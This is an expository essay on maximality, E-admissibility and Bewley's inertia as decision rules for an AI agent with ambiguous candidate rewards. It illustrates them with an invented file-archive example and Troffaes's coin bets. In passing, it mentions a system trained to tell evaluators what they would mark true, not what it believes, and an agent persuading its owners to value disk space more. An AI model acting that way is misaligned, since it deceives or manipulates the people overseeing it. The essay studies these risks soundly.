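# Incomplete preferences, inertia and E-admissibility as cautious decision rules when the reward is ambiguous

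## The problem and the basic ideas

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of acts, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Standard theory excludes this with the completeness axiom, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Maximality, E-admissibility and inertia are decision rules for an agent that drops this axiom but still has to choose. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed them mainly for people who cannot assign a single probability to each state of the world. The same rules also suit an agent that can predict the results of its acts well enough but is unsure how good those results are.

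Uncertainty about the value of outcomes is common in machine learning. Designers often steer a system with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does or brings about. They often let the system infer this function from examples. Several reward functions, called candidate rewards, may fit the examples equally well but rank new acts differently. An agent with several candidate rewards has to decide what to do when an act scores high under one and very low under another.

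### How an agent ends up with several candidates

The ambiguity usually comes from a concept whose features occurred together in training but don't always do so later. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call this model splintering. Before the twentieth century, they point out, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because lasting unresponsiveness and decay of the brain came with it. Once medicine had advanced, a police machine using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. When the reward depends on a concept that splinters, several rewards agree on the training data but differ in the world. Their simplest example has two sets of pictures, wolves on snow and foxes on grass. A program can sort these pictures by telling white from green, but it will then fail on a wolf in a meadow. In CoinRun, a platform game, agents trained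 with the coin on the right of the level tended to ignore it and run to the right when researchers moved it.

A reward can become ambiguous when the agent's own abilities change, even if the world does not. *Research projects*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that cannot move and earns reward for using a laser to shift black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view. When it gains the ability to walk around, it can change what counts as "bottom right" by turning round, so its old reward has at least two obvious extensions.

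Suppose a person compares two courses of behaviour and prefers the second. This rules out every reward function under which the first earns more. Each further comparison or demonstration may rule out others. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of reward functions consistent with every comparison and demonstration the feasible set.

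More examples can shrink the set, though not necessarily to one member. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. Ambiguity can also remain when the feedback is perfect. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. It might have learned to report what it believes, or to give the answers that human evaluators would mark as true. Either way, it earns the same reward as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system.

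This ambiguity does no harm when the candidate rewards all lead to the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a learner that only needs the best policy can use any reward with the same best policies as the true one. When the candidates lead to different behaviour, most existing methods are rather crude. According to Lazzati and Metelli, they pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much harm a wrong choice would do.

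Asking people is better, if there is someone to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method for a robot to work out which features its demonstrations left open and request new demonstrations aimed at those features. But an agent may have to act before the answer comes, and the people it would ask may not have made up their minds. For such cases, Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the worst loss over the feasible set, because no probability distribution over its members is available. Maximality, E-admissibility and inertia can start from the same premise, but they do not derive a complete ranking from it.

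### A worked case: the archive

Suppose an agent looks after a shared archive of files. In training, its only job was to find damaged copies of a file and merge them into one sound copy. Each merge both freed space and saved a record, so a reward for free space and a reward for preserving records fit the examples equally well. Now the archive is nearly full, and much of it is old files that have only one copy and that nobody has opened for years. The agent can leave them alone, delete them, make a second copy of each, or compress them into a format with an error check that makes them slightly safer.

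| Act | Score under "free space" | Score under "records kept" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 10 | −8 |
| Duplicate | −8 | 10 |
| Compress | 2 | 1 |

The story and its figures are invented. Each cell gives the act's score under one candidate reward. To combine the candidates, the agent needs a weighting, which is a set of non-negative weights, one for each candidate, that sum to one. With two candidates, a single number *w* determines the weighting, with *w* on free space and 1 − *w* on records kept. Delete then scores 10*w* − 8(1 − *w*) = 18*w* − 8, Compress scores 2*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + *w*, and Leave scores 0 for any *w*.

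An agent with one fixed weighting can rank all its options. At *w* = 0.5, for example, Delete scores 1 and Compress scores 1.5. The archive agent has no reason to pick one value of *w* over the others, so it works with a weight set, which contains all the weightings it treats as open. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the corresponding set of probabilities to a committee, with one opinion per member.) If the agent excludes nothing, it has the full weight set, which in the archive means every *w* from 0 to 1.

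The agent unanimously prefers one act to another when the first scores higher under every weighting in the weight set. It unanimously prefers Compress to Leave, because Compress scores 1 + *w*, which is above Leave's score of 0 for every *w* from 0 to 1. Two acts are incomparable when neither is unanimously preferred to the other and their scores are not equal under every weighting. Delete and Leave are incomparable, because Delete scores higher when *w* is above 4/9 and Leave scores higher when *w* is below it.

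Unanimity depends on the weight set as well as on the candidates. Suppose the owners tell the agent that space deserves at least half the weight. Then *w* runs from 0.5 to 1 and Delete scores at least 1 at every remaining weighting, so the agent has a unanimous preference for Delete over Leave, even though Delete still scores −8 under records kept. The agent cannot have this preference with the full weight set, which includes the weighting that puts all the weight on records kept.

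### Incomparable acts are not equally good acts

Being incomparable is different from being about equally good, as the small-improvement test shows. Suppose the agent has two compression programs, and each scores (2, 1). The agent is indifferent between them because they are equal under every weighting. If one program is improved slightly, to (2.1, 1.1), the agent has a unanimous preference for it. If Delete gets the same small improvement, to (10.1, −7.9), it remains incomparable with Leave, because Leave still scores higher when most of the weight is on records kept. With the full weight set, Delete would have to gain more than 8 points under both candidates before the agent had a unanimous preference for it over Leave.

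There is a borderline case. An act that scores (0, 5) counts as incomparable with Leave under the full weight set, since the two tie when all the weight is on free space, yet the slightest improvement to that act tips the balance. So the test has to run in both directions. If the agent is indifferent, a small improvement to either act is enough. If the acts are incomparable, there is always at least one of them for which a sufficiently small improvement is not enough. (In the borderline case it is Leave, which at (0.1, 0.1) still falls behind at most weightings.)

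An observer who sees only choices cannot run the test. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) remarks that a person who chooses one thing over another either will or will not take a small bribe to switch, so if choice defines preference, no two options count as incomparable. Bewley rejects that definition. In his theory, preferences explain only some choices, and a person can pick arbitrarily between incomparable options without being inconsistent. A designer who can read the agent's scores and weight set is in a better position than an observer who sees only choices.

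The difference matters when an agent chooses at random. An agent that is indifferent between two compression programs loses nothing by tossing a coin, but if it tosses a coin between Delete and Leave, it may destroy records that its owners wanted, a loss of 8. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a related distinction in its method, where the robot queries users to separate features that the demonstrations underspecified from features that the users really do not care about.

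### The three rules and where they come from

In the archive's terms, the rules are these:

- Maximality, from Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991): the agent may take any available act, provided it has no unanimous preference for some single alternative over that act.
- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi set out in 1974 and again in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980): the agent may take any act that scores best among those available under at least one weighting in the weight set.
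- Inertia, which Bewley proposed in a discussion paper of 1986 that reached print in 2002: the agent keeps to its default act, or status quo, unless it has a unanimous preference for an alternative over the default.

The idea behind all of them is older. Keynes held in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. For preferences, Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that does not assume every pair of alternatives is comparable, as a counterpart to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the standard account of choice between gambles by expected utility. One of the theorems was wrong, but Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. An agent with a short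 list of candidate rewards and the full weight set roughly meets this condition.

Levi came to the subject from the theory of belief. In Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* and the books that followed, a person may know their own mind and still decline to name a probability, because they have judged that the evidence does not warrant a number and that any number would be arbitrary. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) credits E-admissibility to the statistician I. J. Good as well as to Levi. Walley's book drew together a separate line of work in statistics, by C. A. B. Smith, Peter Williams and others, and did much to establish "imprecise probability" as the field's name.

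Bewley took up Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, to explain economic puzzles such as why people who disagree so seldom bet against each other. He says he arrived at the theory out of exasperation, after failing to explain rigid wages and layoffs by other means. He claims no originality for incomplete preferences, but he thought his emphasis on inertia was new, because the statisticians before him had taken it for granted that nobody accepts a gamble without preferring it to nothing. He acknowledges that inertia is an extra assumption, which a rational agent can consistently adopt but which does not follow from rationality.

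### From unknown probabilities to unknown rewards

Work on these rules has mostly dealt with unknown probabilities, so applying them to an unknown reward takes a translation. Troffaes gives the example of choosing among several bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. If we replace "heads" with "free space is the right reward" and "tails" with "records kept is the right reward", each bet has the form of a row in the archive table. The candidate reward replaces the unknown state of the world, and an act's score under a candidate replaces its payoff in a state. A weighting replaces a probability distribution, and the weight set replaces the set of distributions. The full weight set corresponds to the set of all distributions, which Troffaes calls complete ignorance.

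The arithmetic carries over unchanged, but some of the assumptions behind it need more care. Troffaes assumes that the decision does not influence how the coin lands. An agent that can persuade its owners to care more about disk space violates the corresponding condition, because its act affects which reward is right. Troffaes also measures every payoff on one utility scale that does not vary with the state. Two candidate rewards do not come with a common unit, so the 10 in one column of the archive table is comparable with the 10 in the other only because the example stipulates it.

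A coin also lands eventually, whereas nothing may ever reveal which candidate was right, and perhaps none is. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two uses of a set of probabilities. It can describe a person who has a definite probability but can state it only roughly or, on Levi's own view, a person who may rationally have no definite probability at all. Likewise, the archive's owners may have an exact trade-off between space and records that the agent has failed to learn, or they may never have settled on one. More questions would narrow the weight set towards a single weighting in the first case, but in the second the owners would first have to decide on a trade-off.

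Economists have a theory for the second case too. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which calls for a set of probabilities, from indecisiveness in tastes, which calls for a set of utility functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) gives the representation theorem for utilities. If *w* is a belief, *w* = 0.7 means that free space is 70% likely to be the right reward, whereas if *w* is a taste, it is a rate of exchange between space and records. The definition of unanimous preference is the same on both readings. In AI research, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends the second reading. It objects that work on making AI systems act on human values tends to assume complete preferences, when people may hold values that have no common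 measure.

How useful the rules are to the archive agent depends on three questions. The first is whether they amount to a veto rule, which lets an agent leave the default only for an act that scores higher under every candidate. With Leave as the default, a veto rule forbids Delete, because Delete scores −8 under records kept. Maximality and E-admissibility do not use a default, so it is far from obvious that they forbid Delete too. Inertia does use one, so the second question is what default it needs and who should supply it. Leave seems the natural choice for an archive unless a scheduled clean-up is already running, in which case carrying on as before means Delete. The third question is what happens to the agent's unanimous preferences as the table grows beyond four acts and two candidates. A new file format adds an act, and a complaint about privacy may add a candidate under which Compress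 scores below Leave.

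## Choosing the candidate rewards and their weights

To use maximality, E-admissibility or inertia, a designer has to supply a list of candidate rewards and a weight set. The designer can easily settle the weight set without noticing, because changing the units of one reward can have the same effect as changing its weight.

### Why incomplete preferences lead to a set

An agent with incomplete preferences could keep an arbitrary, incomplete list of which acts it prefers to which. Representation theorems give a reason to use a set of reward functions instead. If the preferences obey certain axioms, there is a set of reward functions such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when every function in the set ranks the first act higher.

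The theorem closest to reward ambiguity is the one by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which deals with lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates it and extends it. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
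- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare (independence). If Compress is at least as good as Leave, then a coin toss between Compress and Delete is at least as good as a coin toss between Leave and Delete, and vice versa.
- A preference that holds all the way along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit (continuity).

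Standard expected utility theory adds completeness to these axioms, and the four together give a single utility function. Without completeness, they give a set of utility functions, and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The archive agent's candidate rewards can serve as these functions. Leonetti proves that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes, the theorem holds whenever the possible outcomes can be listed, even in an infinite list, and can fail otherwise. The theorem's condition allows ties, but unanimous preference as defined earlier does not. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, narrows this gap by showing that the set can be chosen so that a strictly preferred lottery has strictly higher expected utility under every function.

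Bewley does the reverse, using one utility function and a set of probabilities. Theorem 1 drops completeness from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty, which leaves six assumptions. A preference conditional on an event depends only on what the acts yield if the event happens. More utility in some state, with no less in any other, is better. Strict preference is transitive, and nothing is strictly preferred to itself. Small enough changes do not undo a strict preference. Independence holds as before, and the agent treats events of known probability as having that probability. Bewley derives from these assumptions a closed convex set of probability distributions, meaning one that contains its own boundary and every average of its members. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Restoring completeness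 shrinks the set to one distribution.

Theorem 1 takes the utilities as given. Theorem 2 derives the utility function too, but it has to assume that the agent's preferences are complete once the state is known. If "state" means "which candidate reward is right", this assumes that an agent that knew the right reward would have no gaps in its preferences. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* characterises the opposite case, with one probability distribution and many utilities, in the same setting. It also gives a partial version of completeness that, with independence and continuity, covers just these two cases.

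An agent may also be unsure both what its acts will do and how good the results are. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) represent such an agent with a set of pairs, each containing one probability distribution and one utility function. They need two extra axioms to keep the value of an outcome (nearly) independent of the state in which it occurs. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) also axiomatises the case of incomplete beliefs and tastes. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, present this representation in a form where the agent has a set of distributions and a set of utilities, and prefers one act to another if the first does better under every combination of distribution and utility.

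One could also keep completeness and give up transitivity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares Bewley's rule with a rule of this kind, which counts an act as at least as good as another if it scores at least as high under at least one distribution. In the archive, if *w* can be anything from 0 to 1, this second rule makes Leave at least as good as Delete (take *w* = 0) and Delete at least as good as Compress (take *w* = 1). It does not make Leave at least as good as Compress, because Compress scores higher at every *w*.

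The theorems derive a set of rewards from preferences, while a designer has to choose the set and derive preferences from it. If one accepts independence, the theorems support using unanimity over a set, but they don't specify which rewards belong in it.

### Approval by every candidate and by every weighting

With the full weight set, one act is preferred to another under every weighting exactly when it scores higher under every candidate reward.

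To prove it, let *d*ᵢ be the first act's score minus the second act's score under candidate *i*. Under a weighting with weights *w*ᵢ, the difference is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. If every *d*ᵢ is positive, this sum is positive because it is a weighted average of positive numbers. Conversely, suppose the sum is positive under every weighting. The full weight set includes the weighting that puts all the weight on candidate *i*, which makes the sum equal to *d*ᵢ. So every *d*ᵢ is positive.

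The proof relies on scores being linear in the weights, and its second half also relies on the weight set containing the weightings that put all the weight on one candidate reward. If the designer removes those weightings, the agent can prefer an act to Leave even when one candidate ranks it below Leave, as happened with Delete when the owners gave space at least half the weight. The table below shows each act's lowest score within various weight sets in the archive example. Leave always scores 0, so a positive entry means that the agent prefers the act to Leave under every weighting in the set.

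| Weight on free space | Delete | Duplicate | Compress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | −8 | −8 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −2.6 | −2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 only | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With *w* between 0.45 and 0.6, Delete scores at least 0.1 and passes, even though it scores −8 under records kept. In general, if an act gains *G* under one of two candidates and loses *L* under the other, it passes when the smallest weight left open for the first candidate exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). For Delete, that threshold is 8/18, or about 0.444. Raising the lower end of the range from 0.44 to 0.45 therefore lets the agent delete the files, and I doubt many designers would expect such a small change to have that effect.

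Narrowing the set of weights amounts to changing the list of candidates. When *w* ranges from 0.45 to 0.6, an action's lowest score is always at one end of the range, because the score is linear in *w*. The agent therefore behaves as though its candidates were a 45:55 blend and a 60:40 blend of the original two rewards, and it no longer considers either original reward on its own. Delete scores 0.1 under the first blend and 2.8 under the second.

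*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) contains a theorem about sets of weights, with people in the place of candidate rewards. Suppose society's preferences respect unanimity among its members, compare two options only by how people value those two, satisfy independence and continuity, and are not entirely indifferent. Then there is exactly one closed convex set of weightings such that society prefers whichever option does at least as well under all of them. The set of all weightings gives Pareto dominance, which ranks one option above another only when everybody agrees. Larger sets leave more pairs of options unranked.

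Bewley's Theorem 1 never gives the full weight set. Under the second assumption, the borderline act that scores (0, 5) is better than Leave, even though the two tie at *w* = 1. Every distribution in Bewley's set therefore gives every state a positive probability, and because the set is closed, each state's probability has a minimum above zero. Suppose the lowest weight for either candidate is 0.01. An act that scores 1,000 under free space and −10 under records kept then scores at least 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent prefers it to Leave. An agent that meets Bewley's assumptions therefore never has the exact preferences that a veto rule needs. A designer who wants those preferences has to weaken the second assumption, so that an act counts as better only if it is better under every candidate.

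Whether to include blends of the candidate rewards depends on the decision rule. For unanimous preference under the full weight set, blends change nothing, because an option that scores higher than another under every candidate also scores higher under every blend. For E-admissibility, blends can change which options are admissible. Compress is best under an even blend, as the last row of the table shows, but it is best under neither candidate alone, so an agent that checked only the two pure rewards would find it not E-admissible.

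A blend makes sense if *w* is a rate of exchange that the owners have not settled, because they might settle on any value in between. It is harder to justify when beliefs are unsettled too. Nau (2006) observes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that the set of probability-utility pairs that Seidenfeld and colleagues use is typically not convex. For example, one adviser might think that a disk will fail this year with probability 0.9 and put weight 0.2 on free space, while another says 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging their valuations puts weight 0.26 on free space if the disk fails and 0.74 if it doesn't, even though both advisers think the weight doesn't depend on whether the disk fails. An agent that is unsure of both the probabilities and the weights should keep such pairs separate when it looks for E-admissible acts.

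### Rewards without a common unit

Suppose the designer had counted records in single pages instead of bundles of ten. All scores under records kept would be ten times as large, with Delete at −80 and Duplicate at 100, even though the archive is the same. Delete's weighted score would then be 10*w* − 80(1 − *w*) = 90*w* − 80, which lies between −39.5 and −26 for *w* between 0.45 and 0.6. The agent would now unanimously prefer Leave to Delete, the reverse of its earlier preference.

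The same change doesn't affect the comparisons under the full weight set. Delete still scores above 0 at *w* = 1 and below 0 at *w* = 0, so it remains incomparable with Leave, and Compress still scores above 0 at every weight. Multiplying a candidate reward by a positive number never changes the sign of the difference between two acts' scores, and a rule that requires unanimity among the candidates depends only on those signs.

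Leonetti states the uniqueness part of the theorem for utilities as follows. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set after one adds all blends, positive multiples and constant shifts and takes the closure. So one can rescale each function in the set separately without changing the preferences. With a narrow range of *w*, the functions in the set are the blends. One can still rescale a whole blend, but rescaling one ingredient makes a new blend. For example, multiplying records kept by ten has the same effect on preferences as leaving it alone and moving the range of *w* from 0.45–0.6 down to about 0.08–0.13.

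The problem is easier to overlook with probabilities, because a 45% probability seems to mean something whatever the payoffs are. Nau points out that an agent's choices cannot separate its probabilities from state-dependent scale factors on its utilities. Doubling the utilities in one state affects choices just as raising that state's probability would. When the states are candidate rewards, their scales normally differ.

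Economists met the same difficulty in comparing the welfare of different people. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes two extremes. Some models assume exact comparisons between people. Others allow none, and treat as equally desirable all outcomes in which no one can be helped without hurting someone else. The full weight set also makes few comparisons, but it leaves such outcomes incomparable rather than equal. Pivato's own model falls between the extremes by allowing approximate comparisons. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) applies the idea to gains and losses, where one change can sometimes be judged a bigger gain than another.

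To narrow the set of weights, it is better to ask the owners about trades, in the original units and with examples of what the points stand for. Asking them for a number between 0 and 1 will probably produce one that means little. Let *w* be the weight on space and 1 − *w* the weight on records. If the owners say that gaining 11 points of space would be worth losing 9 points of records, then 11*w* is at least 9(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 0.45. If they also say that 4 points of space would not be worth 6 points of records, then *w* is at most 0.6. Nau's theorems include a general version of this procedure, in which a finite list of stated preferences determines the set of all valuations consistent with it.

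A weight set built from trades still works after a change of units. If records count tenfold, the same two answers become 11*w* ≥ 90(1 − *w*) and 4*w* ≤ 60(1 − *w*), so *w* lies between about 0.891 and 0.938, and Delete still scores above 0 over the whole range. This doesn't show that the owners were right to accept the first trade, but they did accept it knowingly.

Rescaling each candidate so that its best and worst available acts are always the same distance apart violates the axiom in Danan's theorem that a comparison of two options should depend only on how those two score. The archive's two columns both run from −8 to 10, so rescaling doesn't change how the original four acts compare. But suppose a fifth act is added, reformatting the whole disk, which nobody wants and which scores 12 for free space and −98 for records. The span of the records column grows from 18 to 108, so rescaling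 shrinks the differences between the original acts in that column. At *w* = 0.4, this changes the result from Leave beating Delete to Delete beating Leave.

If the owners cannot compare the candidate rewards at all, only the full weight set avoids assuming a rate of exchange between them.

### Which candidates to include

Under the full weight set, adding a reward that is a blend of others on the list, or one of them in different units, cannot rule out an act that is acceptable under all the others. For example, a candidate equal to 0.3 of free space plus 0.7 of records kept gives Compress 1.3, and no blend of those two rewards could give it less than 1. The designer therefore needs only the outermost reward functions that fit the evidence. Listing five near-copies of one reward and a single version of another also makes no difference, whereas an agent that took a plain average would favour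 the reward with more copies.

A single outlying candidate can prevent the agent from having a unanimous preference for acting. Suppose one candidate reward gives points for merging damaged copies and subtracts one point for anything done to a file that has only one copy. It fits the training examples perfectly because none of them involved such a file. For a file with only one copy, Delete, Duplicate and Compress each score −1 under this reward. Under the full weight set, the agent then has no unanimous preference for any of them over Leave, and the same would be true if the score were −1,000 or −0.001.

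For almost any new act, someone can construct a candidate reward that fits the examples but ranks the act low. They can start with any reward that fits and lower its score for outcomes that no example covers, which leaves the fit unchanged. So if every reward that fits the examples were included, the candidates would never all rank an act with an unprecedented outcome above one whose score the examples determine. This seems to me the best argument for a plausibility cut-off, a minimum standard beyond fitting the evidence that a reward must meet to be included.

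In Karni and Vierø's model of simple portfolio choice, a wider set makes an investor's preferences more incomplete. The investor then reacts less to changes in security prices, and it is harder to predict which portfolio the investor will hold. An archive agent with too many outlying candidate rewards would likewise keep to the status quo if it followed inertia, and its choices would be hard to predict if it had no rule for choosing among incomparable acts.

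A different mistake is to leave out the true reward. Suppose the owners also want to be able to open their files, and their old software cannot read the compressed format. A reward for easy access also fits the training examples, since each merge made a damaged record readable, but it scores Compress at −20. If this reward is missing from the list, all the listed rewards favor Compress over Leave, so the agent prefers Compress and cannot detect the problem from its scores.

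Unanimity protects against omitting the true reward if it is a blend of candidates on the list, because any act that is better under all of them is also better under the true reward. But if there are finitely many outcomes and the true reward cannot be produced from the list by blending, rescaling and shifting, then adding it would change the agent's preferences, by the uniqueness result above. For some pair of lotteries, every listed candidate ranks the first at least as high as the second, while the true reward ranks the second strictly higher, though the agent may never face a choice between them.

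In the archive, including a reward that needlessly rules out Compress makes the owners miss a gain of 1 or 2 points, while omitting the access reward loses them 20. This favours a longer list of candidate rewards, as long as leaving the files alone is tolerable. If the disk were about to fill up and corrupt its contents, ruling out Compress needlessly could do as much harm as omitting a reward.

A cut-off requires only a rough sorting of the candidates into rewards the owners might have meant and rewards they clearly did not, without a probability for each. One standard is simplicity, which would exclude the reward that has a special clause for single-copy files. Another is to describe the reward to the owners and ask if they recognise it. Either can go wrong, since people sometimes care about odd exceptions, and perhaps an archive's owners do want nobody to touch the only copy of a file.

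Alternatively, we can keep a doubtful candidate but cap its weight, say at 0.05, and leave the other weights free. It can then block an act only if its loss is more than 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) the smallest gain under the others. Compress gains at least 1 under the original two candidates and scores −1 under the reward with the special clause. That reward can no longer block it, because the worst case is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9. If easy access were on the list with the same cap, it would still block Compress, because its loss of 20 would make the worst case 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05.

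So a cap keeps some protection against large losses that a cut-off gives up. But it brings back the problem of units, because if easy access is measured in units ten times as large, the −20 becomes −2 and the objection fails. Its effect also depends on how the designer divides up the list, since ten near-copies capped at 0.05 each could together carry half the weight. A cut-off has neither problem if every weighting of the remaining rewards is allowed. I would use caps for the doubtful candidates if the owners can answer questions about trades, and otherwise a cut-off that errs on the side of letting rewards in.

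## Working out which acts are permitted

Maximality and E-admissibility each define a set of permitted acts from which the agent may choose. With the full weight set, both permit any act that scores higher than all its rivals under a single candidate reward, however badly it scores under the others. Both therefore permit Delete in the archive, and neither restricts the agent to acting only when every candidate reward favours the act. The rules disagree about some acts that are not the best under any weighting, and doing nothing can be one of these.

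### The two definitions

Let *S*(*a*, *w*) be the score of act *a* under the weighting *w*, which is the weighted sum of its scores under the candidates.

- An act *a* is maximal if, for every available act *b*, there is a weighting *w* in the weight set with *S*(*a*, *w*) ≥ *S*(*b*, *w*).
- An act *a* is E-admissible if there is a weighting *w* in the weight set with *S*(*a*, *w*) ≥ *S*(*b*, *w*) for every available act *b*.

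Both definitions use the same inequality, but they reverse the order of "every act" and "a weighting". A maximal act must do at least as well as each rival under some weighting, which may differ from rival to rival, while an E-admissible act must do at least as well as all of them under a single weighting. Every E-admissible act is therefore maximal, because that single weighting can be used for each rival.

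Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference between E-admissibility and maximality with a committee of experts. An act is E-admissible if some expert thinks it is the best. It is maximal if, for each alternative, some expert thinks the act is at least as good, though these can be different experts who agree about very little.

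Under these definitions, a tie can make an act permissible even if no candidate ranks it above the alternative. If the only alternative to Leave is the borderline act that scores (0, 5), the two tie at *w* = 1, so Leave is maximal and even E-admissible. Troffaes avoids this by first removing any act if some alternative does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. Walley's own definition of maximality has the same effect. The problem doesn't arise with the archive's original four acts.

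### The archive with and without Compress

Suppose first that the agent cannot compress files. As before, Delete scores 18*w* − 8, which beats Leave's 0 only when *w* is above 4/9. Duplicate scores 10 − 18*w*, which beats Leave only when *w* is below 5/9. Delete beats Duplicate only when *w* is above 1/2. With the full weight set, the agent therefore has no unanimous preference between any two of the three acts, so all three are maximal.

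Only Delete and Duplicate are E-admissible. They both score 1 at *w* = 1/2, and at any other weighting one of them scores more than 1. Leave always scores 0, so it is never the best act. An agent that follows E-admissibility must therefore delete the old files or duplicate them. A designer who chose the rule for its caution would probably not expect it to forbid leaving the files alone.

The result depends on the size of the gains and losses. If Delete and Duplicate each lost 12 points instead of 8, both would score −1 at *w* = 1/2, and Leave would be the best act for *w* between 5/11 and 6/11. When each of two acts gains under the candidate where the other loses, Leave is E-admissible if and only if the product of the gains is no larger than the product of the losses. In the archive the products are 100 and 64, so Leave is not E-admissible. Changing one candidate's units doesn't affect this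 test, because using units a tenth as large multiplies both products by ten.

Once the agent can compress files, neither rule permits Leave, because the agent has a unanimous preference for Compress over Leave. Compress scores 1 + *w*, which is at least as much as Duplicate when *w* is at least 9/19 (about 0.474) and at least as much as Delete when *w* is at most 9/17 (about 0.529). Compress is E-admissible because it is the best act when *w* is between these two values. The table gives the permitted sets for several menus and weight sets.

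| Available acts | Weight on free space | Maximal | E-admissible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave, Delete | 0 to 1 | Both | Both |
| Leave, Delete, Duplicate | 0 to 1 | All three | Delete, Duplicate |
| All four | 0 to 1 | Delete, Duplicate, Compress | Delete, Duplicate, Compress |
| All four | 0 or 1, nothing between | Delete, Duplicate, Compress | Delete, Duplicate |
| All four | 0.48 to 0.52 | Compress | Compress |

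The fourth row is the case from the previous section in which the agent checks only the pure candidates. E-admissibility then permits two acts that each score −8 under one candidate and excludes the only act that scores higher than Leave under both. A designer who uses E-admissibility should therefore include the blends unless they have good reason to think one of the pure candidates is exactly right.

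In the last row, a narrow weight set leaves only Compress permitted. Troffaes notes that removing weightings can shrink the permitted set under either rule but never enlarge it. Asking the owners about trades between space and records, as in the previous section, can therefore rule out acts but never add any.

### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes compares the rules on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The full example has six bets:

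| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected payoff | Maximal | E-admissible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | No | No |

If someone settles on a single probability of heads, their choice of bet is quite sensitive to it. Bet 2 is best when that probability is below 2/5, bet 3 between 2/5 and 2/3, and bet 1 above 2/3.

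Bets 4 and 6 are both excluded, but only bet 4 also fails a weaker rule called interval dominance, which drops an act only if its highest expected payoff is below another act's lowest. Bet 4 has an expected payoff of at most 2.30, while bet 5 pays 2.35 for certain. Bet 6 passes this test because its range of expected payoffs overlaps with all the others. It fails maximality because bet 1 has a higher expected payoff at every chance of heads from 28% to 70%, though the lead shrinks to 0.02 at 70%.

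The two rules differ on bet 5. It does better than bet 3 when the chance of heads is below 35%, and better than bet 2 when it is above about 41%. It never does better than both at once, so it is maximal but not E-admissible. The worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, selects the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest, which here is bet 5.

Troffaes proves that the following relations hold in general:

- The act with the highest best-case score is E-admissible. At the weighting where it reaches that score, no rival can score more.
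- Every E-admissible act is maximal.
- Every maximal act survives interval dominance. If another act's lowest score were above its highest, the agent would unanimously prefer that other act.
- The act with the highest worst-case score is maximal, because an act that was better under every weighting would have a higher worst case. It need not be E-admissible.

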